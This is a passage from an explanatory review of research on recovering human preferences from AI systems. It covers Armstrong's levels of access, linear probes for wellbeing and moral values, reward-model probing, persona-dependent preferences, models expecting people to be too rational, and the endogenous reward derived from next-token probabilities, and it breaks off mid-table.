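These experiments targeted honesty, factual accuracy, rule-breaking and harm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) targets preferences directly, using a probe trained on 500 labelled examples to label up to 50,000 more for further training. It does this only once. None of these studies takes an agent that has learned about people by acting among them, retrains it on what a probe extracts, and checks over several rounds whether those people are better off.

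### Which part is the preference?

Suppose researchers could understand every step of the agent's computation, or even of a person's. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, distinguishes three levels of access:

| Level | What the observer knows |
|---|---|
| Black box | what the agent would do in any situation |
| White box | the program that produces this behaviour, but not what its parts mean |
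| Structured white box | the program, with its parts labelled "beliefs", "preferences" and so on |

Many programs can produce the same behaviour, and many sets of labels can fit the same program. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simplicity works well for choosing a program but not for choosing the labels. For example, suppose the diner's choice on one evening comes from a program with two parts, A and B. The program multiplies the numbers that A and B give each place and picks the place with the higher product.

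| | Café | Doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 1 | 0.8 |
| Part B | 0.7 | 1 |
| A × B | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An observer who can see the whole program still can't tell whether A holds the diner's tastes and B the chances that each place is open, or the reverse. In the first case, the diner likes the café best but goes for doughnuts because the café may be shut. In the second, the diner likes doughnuts best.

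To find out, the observer could show the diner a sign with the café's opening hours and see which number changes. If the 0.7 in part B rises to 1, B probably holds beliefs. But this assumes that news about opening hours changes beliefs and not tastes. Armstrong proposes other assumptions of this kind, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Each assumption rules out some of the possible labels, but the observer can't derive any of them from the program.

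One objection is that the program may have no part that corresponds to preferences. The diner's choices might come from hunger, habit and the smell of doughnuts, and "what the diner wants" might be a summary that onlookers calculate from all three. Armstrong largely accepts this. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we choose, rather than a fact about the agent. He compares this view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's stance is instead to work out what people want so that we can act on it.

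A probe can still be useful if Armstrong is right, because it can combine many activations into a summary even if no single part of the network is the preference. Human labels determine what the probe summarises, so they supply the normative assumption that the behaviour and the program both lack. For the robot that sells doughnuts, a probe trained on the label "bought a doughnut" and one trained on "was glad of it the next day" would pick out different things from the same activations, and the second might pick out very little.

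No one knows how many labels this takes. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, an algorithm can learn the categories from a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The brain reuses the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral views about purity draw on disgust, and some biases may resemble tastes more than they resemble other biases. The algorithm would then fit the labelled examples but make large mistakes elsewhere. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't help, because the examples don't define the categories well enough.

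In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of, since different biases affect their actions and their approval. If the diner buys doughnuts but approves when an assistant books the café, the difference is evidence of temptation. Martin expects people would still have to say what counts as a bias, though perhaps much less often.

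Wichers's experiment can't show which scenario is closer to the truth, because its programmer decided exactly when the simulated human was content. A harder test would be to train a probe on examples of one kind of mistake, such as giving in to a smell, and check whether it recognises another, such as a false belief about opening hours.

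## Probing language models for what people value

Wichers's agents learned about people only when people could affect their reward. A language model, by contrast, is trained to predict the next word of text, and knowing about people helps with this because much of that text describes what people want and how they react when they get it. Once a review has called the doughnuts stale, a low rating or a demand for a refund becomes more likely, and thanks become less likely. A model that tracks how well things are going for the people in a text can use that one quantity to predict many different words.

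This is a reason to look for such a representation, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. A model might instead learn thousands of separate facts about stale doughnuts, sore feet and late buses, with no common scale for comparing them. Researchers use probes to test whether a model has such a scale.

### Finding a direction

Researchers call the list of weights in a linear probe its direction. One common way to find a direction is:

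1. Write pairs of sentences that differ in the quality of interest and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record its activations at the same layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the worse sentence in each pair from those for the better one, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. Test this direction on new pairs, preferably about new subjects.

Suppose a model has only three activations:

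| Sentence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was hot. | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup was cold. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The doughnut was fresh. | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The doughnut was stale. | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The average difference is 2 for the first activation and 0 for the others, so the direction measures only how good the food is. This depends on the choice of pairs. Comparing only the hot soup with the stale doughnut gives differences of 2, −4 and −4, and a probe with those weights would rank cold soup above a fresh doughnut.

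Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using labels. In the table, the first principal component would measure the kind of food, because two activations track that and only one tracks quality. Applying PCA to the differences in activations within pairs helps, because whatever the two sentences share cancels out.

### A single component for wellbeing

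*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this idea, used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of everyday scenarios, and the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush, and its bristles feel soft in one scenario and hurt their gums in the other.

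The researchers studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They ran PCA on the embeddings of the training scenarios, then used the labels to fit a simple classifier to the resulting scores. With a single component, the labels serve to identify little more than which end of the scale corresponds to pleasant scenarios.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, first component only | 73.9% |
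| BERT-large, fine-tuned on the whole training set | 74.6% |
| Best result with 300 components | 81.8% |

Nobody had trained the OpenAI model for this task, yet the first principal component of its embeddings of the scenarios was closely related to pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios contributed to this. The benchmark's pairs were written to differ in pleasantness, and in a random mixture of recipes and tax forms the first component would probably be something else. BERT-large is also an older and less capable model, so the comparison doesn't show that one component can match fine-tuning of the same network.

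Within each of the four families tested, larger models were at least as accurate as smaller ones when 300 components were used. With only the first component, a larger model sometimes did worse, as happened with Microsoft's DeBERTa. One possible reason is that a large model represents pleasantness well but also represents other things that vary more. The researchers trust the trend for 300 components more because those results depend less on the wording of the prompt.

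Results also depended on small choices of method. An earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reported 73.7% from the first component with PCA on differences within pairs, but at most 68.4% with PCA on single scenarios. The 73.9% in the later paper came from single scenarios. The earlier write-up also found that a prompt that helped one model could hurt another.

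### Doing without human labels

More recent work tries to remove the labels altogether. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It works with the probabilities that a model gives to the words "True" and "False", instead of with activations:

1. Give a few moral claims random labels.
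2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one.
3. Score the whole set. The score rises if the model can easily predict each label from the others, and falls if labels contradict each other, for example if A is better than B and B is better than A.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. Sometimes keep it even if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The researchers applied this to models trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. The table shows accuracy on two parts of ETHICS for the models' direct answers and for the algorithm's labels.

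| Model | Everyday morality, asked directly | Everyday morality, algorithm | Utilitarianism, asked directly | Utilitarianism, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 86% | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 96% | 49% | 60% |

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters also improved on utilitarianism, from 76% to 82%. The utilitarianism task only asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant, which casts doubt on Alizadeh and colleagues' view that results are weaker there because weighing consequences for several people is difficult. In one of their examples, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles or gets tired enough to nap. The results may be weaker because many pairs are close in pleasantness. The older OpenAI model's 73.9% also suggests that the smaller models may represent more about pleasantness than the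 algorithm can extract, although the two studies used different test samples.

Coherent labels can still be wrong, since a widespread prejudice may be coherent too. The researchers therefore also tested 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups. The algorithm's labels were wrong for 4.1% of these, compared with 12% for the same models asked directly. All the models did better on statements about the rights people should have than on statements about the rights they do have. A model that denies that some group has a right may be describing the world correctly, so this difference may not be bias. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its answers in training.

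### What reward models represent

A reward model gives each answer one number, which doesn't show why the answer scored well. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in the activations the model uses to compute this number. They froze each reward model and trained classifiers on its activations to assess six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

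No reward model ranked high on all six. For example, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% on harmlessness and 72.6% on correctness, while RM-Mistral-7B scored 67.3% and 74.5%. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may focus on some qualities and neglect others, or that current training methods may fail to balance them.

Some of these scores may come from classifiers that always gave the most common label. That would explain why five of the reward models, built on different language models, have exactly the same accuracy on complexity (90.9%), and why two of those five also have the same accuracy on correctness (74.5%). If so, GPM-LLaMA's 72.6% on correctness is worse than it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

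Huo and colleagues found better evidence that the activations are useful. They clustered the activations for labelled examples, then trained a language model with a reward model, ignoring any answer whose activations lay far from every cluster. The resulting model's answers beat those of the starting model 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. Distance from the labelled examples therefore seems to indicate when a reward is unreliable.

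### Recovering the feedback a model received

Developers use such rewards to train language models, and a probe may show what the trained model learned from them. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward depended on a published list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4.

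The researchers then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", and counted the distance for "great" as positive and the distance for "awful" as negative. A second network condensed the activations, and a probe learned to predict the signed distances from the condensed versions. If the language model had learned the feedback accurately, the probe's predictions should match the ratings.

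The probe's scores mostly didn't match the words' ratings. The best of the three models had a rank correlation of 0.093, so the probe put two words in the right order about 55% of the time. The other two correlations were too small to distinguish from chance. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although the word's rating was 2.7.

The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting the sign right for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative words. The two results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same words, since signs this accurate should produce a rank correlation above 0.3 even if the order is otherwise random.

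In two further tasks, the researchers trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the probes only had to classify a text as positive or negative, which they did with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the researchers compared the film-review probes only with a probe that had random weights, not with the same language models before feedback training. A model that has never received feedback can presumably also distinguish praise from abuse. The experiments show that probes can easily recover the sign of the feedback from activations, but not that feedback training put it there. The probes mostly could not recover the strength of the feedback.

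### Do human-like representations help?

A machine may also learn someone's values more easily if it groups things as people do. A simple method is to predict the value of a new action by averaging the values of known actions, weighted by their similarity to the new one. Suppose someone rates stealing sweets 20 out of 100 and giving to charity 90. If the machine gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.9 to stealing sweets and 0.1 to giving to charity, it predicts a value of 27. If it treats stealing a bicycle as equally similar to both, it predicts 55 and may steal the bicycle.

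*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated the actions on ten scales, such as morality, fairness and loyalty, and also judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers then gave simple learning agents the similarities computed by various language models. Each agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received people's ratings as rewards. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

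The table shows correlations with how closely a language model's similarities matched people's. "Bad" means a rating below 50.

| Scale | Average rating of new actions chosen | Bad choices among new actions | Bad choices while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

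More human-like similarities clearly helped the agents choose among new actions on all ten scales except difficulty. The evidence that these similarities made learning safer is weak. On four scales, including morality, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-like representations support safe exploration.

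The experiment also doesn't show that a machine can learn one person's values more easily, because the ratings were averages over 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty was the exception because it varies so much from person to person. If so, the method may work worst for the diner's more personal tastes.

### Whose preferences does a probe measure?

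The averaging is one case of a general problem. A probe learns to predict its labels, which always come from particular people. The ETHICS labels come from crowdworkers who ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical American, and other workers removed the sets on which people disagreed. High accuracy on these labels shows that a model represents opinions that these workers share, but it provides little evidence about questions on which people differ.

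A probe for feedback may not measure anything that people value. In one of their tasks, Marks and colleagues trained the models to prefer toxic answers, and the probes were just as accurate at identifying what the training had rewarded.

Language models add another complication, because they can write as different characters. A chatbot writes as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make it play a villain. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the preferences of these characters. They asked two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the models' activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma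 and 0.94 for Qwen.

The controls used to study these chatbots' preferences would be just as useful for a probe meant to measure human preferences. For the first control, a **text-encoder baseline**, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate embedding model, which represents the content of a task but not the chatbot's attitude to it. This probe also predicted the utilities, so part of the original accuracy could come from recognising topics. The probes on the chatbots did better, and their advantage grew on topics missing from the training data.

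The second control changed the character and kept the task the same. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave the model an answer that carried out the task. The table shows, for Gemma, the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

| Character | Probe on Gemma | Probe on text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
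| Villain | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma scored harmful tasks above harmless ones when the character preferred them. In Qwen, the gap between the two narrowed but did not reverse. Even in Gemma, the probe trained on the assistant predicted the villain's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. This was still better than using the assistant's own utilities as the prediction, since their correlation with the villain's was −0.15.

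The third control was a causal test. The researchers added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same kind of intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate for Qwen. A probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model uses the probe's direction to choose.

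How a probe should respond to a change of character depends on whose preferences it is meant to measure:

| Preferences of | Source of labels | Score when the model plays a villain |
|---|---|---|
| people in general | a broad sample of people | should stay the same |
| particular raters | those raters | should stay the same |
| the character | the character's choices | should change |
| the model itself | choices under many characters | should stay the same |

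The reversal in Gemma is evidence that the probe measures the current character's preferences. The same reversal would be a serious fault in a probe for what people value, because people's values don't change when a chatbot plays a villain. There may be nothing to measure for the last row, since Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the characters, which might belong to the model itself, and found no clear sign of them.

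An assistant for the diner needs a score that follows one person's tastes. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adores or hates cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed, and these changes closely tracked the changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed only the last sentence of a ten-sentence biography, which said whether a character loved or disliked some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the task related to that subject had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks. A description of the diner might change the scores in the same way, but they would then reflect the model's predictions about someone who fits the description, and the real diner may differ.

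### Expecting people to be too rational

A language model's expectations about people can also be systematically wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. They compared the predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (average payout). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to what people did.

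The same assumption affects inferences about what people want. Suppose an observer thinks the diner is equally likely to prefer either restaurant, with a utility difference of 1.39 in each case, and then sees the diner choose doughnuts once. With β at 1, the probability that the diner prefers doughnuts rises to 80%. An observer who assumes a β of 3 would put it at 98%, treating a choice that may have been a mistake as almost conclusive evidence of a preference.

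Asking people to check the model's inferences may not reveal the error. In a second task, Liu and colleagues gave models 47 observations of people's choices from an earlier psychological study and compared the models' conclusions about what each person liked with those of the study's participants. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants', because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

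No one seems to have repeated the prediction test on the newest models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Much of it concerns what models choose for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble instead of a certain sum:

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |
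| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |

Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models' choices follow expected value more closely when they reason before answering. In Liu's experiments, GPT-4o followed expected value almost as closely when making its own choices as when predicting other people's, so a model that chooses this way may also predict that people will. But a model could choose this way and still predict other people's mistakes correctly.

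People are also inconsistent in ways that models don't reproduce. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted separate rationality parameters for gains and losses. People scored 0.53 for gains and 0.022 for losses, so their choices between losses were close to random. Several models, including GPT-4.1, chose more consistently between losses than between gains.

Other studies suggest that excessive rationality is only one way models get people wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, a 2025 study of simulated lottery choices, GPT-4o and o1-mini were more cautious than the people they were imitating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models play games more as classical theory prescribes and less as people do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that more advanced models gave more human-like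 answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat or an upgrade, as when it presented the purchase as a practical matter. People's choices shift in the same direction, in theory because they start to care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these two changes, both appeared in only 26% of model-prompt combinations. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the behaviour more human-like.

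A developer therefore can't correct for this by assuming that every model overestimates β. It is safer to test whether the model can predict where the diner went on past evenings withheld from it, including some when the diner was tired, hurried or tempted. If it predicts the café every time, it probably leaves out whatever leads the diner to the doughnut shop.

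## Reading a reward function from a language model's output probabilities

Researchers may be able to infer preferences from a language model's predictions, without a probe or labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They derive it by treating the model's training as inverse reinforcement learning, with the people who wrote the training text as the demonstrators.

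### From probabilities to rewards

The derivation has four steps:

1. Treat writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a token always has the same result, so nothing is left to chance, and γ is 1.
2. Treat the model as a policy. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits f(s,a) into probabilities: π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(f(s,a′)/α). A maximum-entropy person chooses by the same formula, with soft Q-values in place of logits.
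3. Compare the two training problems. This form of maximum-entropy IRL looks for the Q-values that make the demonstrated actions most probable. Next-token training looks for the logits that make the training text most probable. These are the same problem, so the logits are a valid set of soft Q-values.
4. Subtract the future. A soft Q-value includes all later reward, so the reward for one token is what remains after removing the value of the next state. This calculation is called the inverse soft Bellman operator.

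If V(s) = α · log Σ exp(f(s,a)/α) is the soft value of a state, the last step gives

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − V(s′) = α · log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole reply, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the following step. With the value after the last token set to 0, this leaves

reward of a reply = α · log π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it has no effect on comparisons between them.

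Suppose the diner asks a model where to eat, α is 1, and two possible replies have two tokens each:

| Token | Probability | V before | V after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.39 |
| "café" | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "some" | 0.05 | 5 | 7 | −5.00 |
| "doughnuts" | 0.01 | 7 | 0 | 2.39 |

The first reply has a probability of 0.02 and a total reward of about 1.1. The second has a probability of 0.0005 and a total reward of about −2.6. The rewards differ by ln 40, or about 3.7, because the first reply is 40 times as probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would therefore prefer the first reply 97.6% of the time.

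The rewards for single tokens mean much less than the total for the reply. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) had already derived a similar reward from a next-token model in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*. They point out that adding the same number to every logit in one context leaves the probabilities unchanged. But adding 4 to all the logits that follow "the" changes the reward for "the" from 0.39 to −3.61 and the reward for "café" from 0.70 to 4.70. This is potential shaping. The two changes cancel, so the total for the reply stays the same.

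The derivation is sound, but it doesn't show that the reward reflects human preferences. Its formula is a special case of the one that Cao and colleagues gave for every reward function that fits a person whose behaviour follows the maximum-entropy model. The formula applies to any policy, so a model trained on spam has an endogenous reward that favours spam. Whether people prefer the more probable replies depends on who wrote the training text and why.

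### When common means preferred

Reading the endogenous reward as a human preference requires assuming that the writers of the training text behave like a single Boltzmann-rational agent with one reward function. This assumption is reasonable for some qualities, such as correct spelling and complete sentences. Most writers aim for these, so errors are rarer than the correct forms.

The assumption fails for popular errors. Suppose that writers who discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon repeat the myth three times as often as they correct it. A model that predicts them accurately gives the myth three times the probability of the correction. The myth's reward is therefore higher by ln 3, or 1.10, which implies that people prefer the myth 75% of the time. These writers may all have wanted to tell the truth, but most of them believed the myth. The derivation has no term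 for beliefs, so their false belief appears in the reward as a preference.

A reply's probability also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose 90% of people would send the diner to the café, using 100 equally common wordings, while the other 10% would all write "Doughnuts". Each café reply then has a probability of 0.9%, and "Doughnuts" has 10%. The endogenous reward therefore implies a 92% preference for "Doughnuts" over any one of the café replies.

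A prompt can reduce some of these problems by asking for the answer of, say, a careful astronomer. Li and colleagues tested how much prompts matter by giving a model instructions for four fields (academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment) and using its endogenous reward to choose between pairs of answers. Each instruction worked best in its own field, with accuracies between 63% and 77%. With the entertainment instruction, accuracy on academic answers fell to 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward therefore depends heavily on whose answer the prompt requests, so it is hard to regard the unprompted reward as what people in general want.

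### How well it picks the better answer

Li and colleagues also used RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must identify the better of two answers. They compared the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with reward models trained on preference data. They also asked the chatbot directly whether each answer was good.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average over difficulty levels |
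|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, dedicated | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, dedicated | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| Chatbot asked directly | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward does much better than the best dedicated model on chat and slightly worse on everything else. On average it matches that model, even though it needs no further training. But Qwen's developers had also trained this chatbot on preferences, so the result doesn't show what next-token prediction achieves alone.

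The score tested on RM-Bench also differed from the one in the derivation. The researchers gave each token's reward 0.93 times the weight of the previous token's, with a minimum weight of 0.03, so the first token counted fully, the tenth about half, and the fiftieth 3%. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Adding 4 to the logits after "the" would change the café reply's score from 1.04 to 0.76, even though every probability stays the same. The benchmark result is therefore evidence that a scoring rule built from logits is useful, but not that a reply's log-probability measures how much people prefer it.

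### What the error bound covers

Li and colleagues prove that the preferences implied by the endogenous reward can't be far from those of the writers if the model predicts the writers well:

error in the preference probability ≤ α · H · ε / 2

H is the number of tokens in a reply, and ε is the largest difference between the model's log-probability for a token and the writers', over all tokens and contexts. For 100-token replies with α = 1, an ε of 0.001 limits the error to 5 percentage points, but an ε of 0.01 limits it only to 50, which is almost no guarantee. A real model's ε could easily be larger than 0.01, because ε is the worst case over every context, including very rare ones.

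A second theorem concerns a model before and after reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Before this training, the model's shortfall from the writers' performance grows at most in proportion to H² · ε, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. After it, the limit is proportional to H · ε. These are upper limits, so the theorem doesn't prove that the trained model is better. In practice, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

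Both theorems measure error against the reward function that the writers are assumed to have pursued. If the writers repeat a myth, a model that predicts them perfectly has an ε of 0, but its endogenous reward still favours the myth. Li and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that training on this reward may amplify a model's existing biases.

### Implicit against dedicated reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study a close relative of the endogenous reward. Their implicit reward model scores a reply by how much training has raised its log-probability:

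r(reply) = β · ln [π(reply | prompt) / π_ref(reply | prompt)]

Here π_ref is the model before training, and β sets the scale. Unlike the endogenous reward, this reward comes from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A dedicated reward model can start from the same network and use the same pairs and loss, but it computes the score from the network's activations.

In a small experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrased replies, the dedicated models remained perfect, but the implicit models, which had learned to prefer particular words, were right only about 2% of the time.

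Training causes this problem because raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of a reply lowers the total probability of all the other possible first words, including "Certainly". A dedicated model doesn't have this problem, because its score depends on activations, which tend to be similar for replies that mean the same thing.

Larger experiments, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave a more mixed result:

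| Training pairs | Test pairs | Dedicated | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | maths with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't fully explain that advantage.

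They do rule out one popular explanation for the weakness, that an implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The models identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but produced no correct routes.

These results don't directly refute Li and colleagues, because their reward involves no training on pairs. But the endogenous reward also scores exact wordings, as the example of the 100 ways of recommending the café shows. Researchers could test this directly by paraphrasing the answers in RM-Bench and checking whether the endogenous reward still scores the same ones higher.

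### Trivial text and its corrections

Training a model on its own endogenous reward also pushes it towards safe, formulaic text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this drift triviality bias in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They explain it by proving that, at any single step, the policy with the highest average log-probability always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a model recommends the café 80% of the time and doughnuts 20%. With α at 1, its average reward is −0.50, while always recommending the café would score −0.22, so training stops it recommending doughnuts. But the derivation assumed a person who also gets an entropy bonus for variety. With that bonus, the original model scores −0.50 + 0.50 = 0, the highest possible score, and training would change nothing. The gains from this kind of training therefore come from dropping the bonus and treating the less common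 replies as errors, which makes sense for slips in a mathematical proof but is wrong for a diner who likes variety or a question on which people reasonably disagree.

The correction uses two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning on good writing (π_b) and one from after (π_s):

r = log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s / π_b)

The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and shrinks towards zero for tokens that are nearly certain. Suppose k and λ are both 1, a stock phrase has a probability of 0.6 before and after fine-tuning, and a fresher phrase rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The added term leaves the stock phrase's reward at −0.51 but raises the fresher phrase's from −1.61 to 0.23, so the fresher phrase now has the higher reward.

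For a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on good writing, the uncorrected reward improved eight of nine writing scores, and the corrected reward improved all nine. The literature and art score rose from 63.1 to 64.6 without the correction and to 67.8 with it. Wang and colleagues also had three language models pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts. On average, the uncorrected reward was slightly lower for these sentences than for ordinary ones, while the corrected reward was higher. Language models judged the writing throughout, so the results may partly reflect tastes that the judges share with the model being trained.

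Another team, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), reached a similar derivation for fine-tuned models in *Beyond Imitation* but found the plain log-probability less useful as a reward. Every additional token lowers a reply's probability, so the reward favours short replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, models trained on this reward beat the fine-tuned model less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues probably avoided this problem by averaging the reward over a reply's length. *Beyond Imitation* instead subtracts the log-probability that a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning assigns to the reply, and the resulting models won 55 to 67% of the time.

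Both corrections favour text that fine-tuning made more likely, so the result depends on which text the developers chose for fine-tuning. That choice is a normative assumption about whose writing is worth imitating. The original method had seemed not to need such an assumption.

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also accept the derivation but object that the reward measures how likely a statement is, not whether it is true. Their method generates several solutions to a problem, keeps those that pass a final check, and penalises steps that depart from what the remaining solutions have in common. They report accuracy 8.5 to 14.2% higher than with the standard endogenous reward. The final check adds information that the probabilities lack, but no similar check exists for questions such as where the diner should eat.

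These replies dispute how the mathematics of Li and colleagues is used, not the mathematics itself. They treat the endogenous reward as a helpful training signal that needs correcting, which is weaker than claiming that a language model already contains what people want.

### Recovering the reward behind a fine-tuned model

IRL can also treat a language model's outputs as demonstrations, to find out what its developers trained it to do. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a known reward function. The researchers trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward function. They then tried to recover that function by fitting a linear score to a language model's activations, so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text by a wide margin.

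They report that the recovered reward functions predict human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, though the detailed results are 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. These figures measure how often a reward function correctly classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic, on 500 sentences kept back from training, half of them toxic. Nobody compared two answers and said which they preferred.

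Those scores are slightly higher than the original reward function's, which is a reason for caution because a perfect copy would make the same mistakes and score the same. The fitting also used sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the fitted reward function may reflect that sorting as well as the trained model's behaviour.

A better test is to train a new model on the recovered reward. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

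| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
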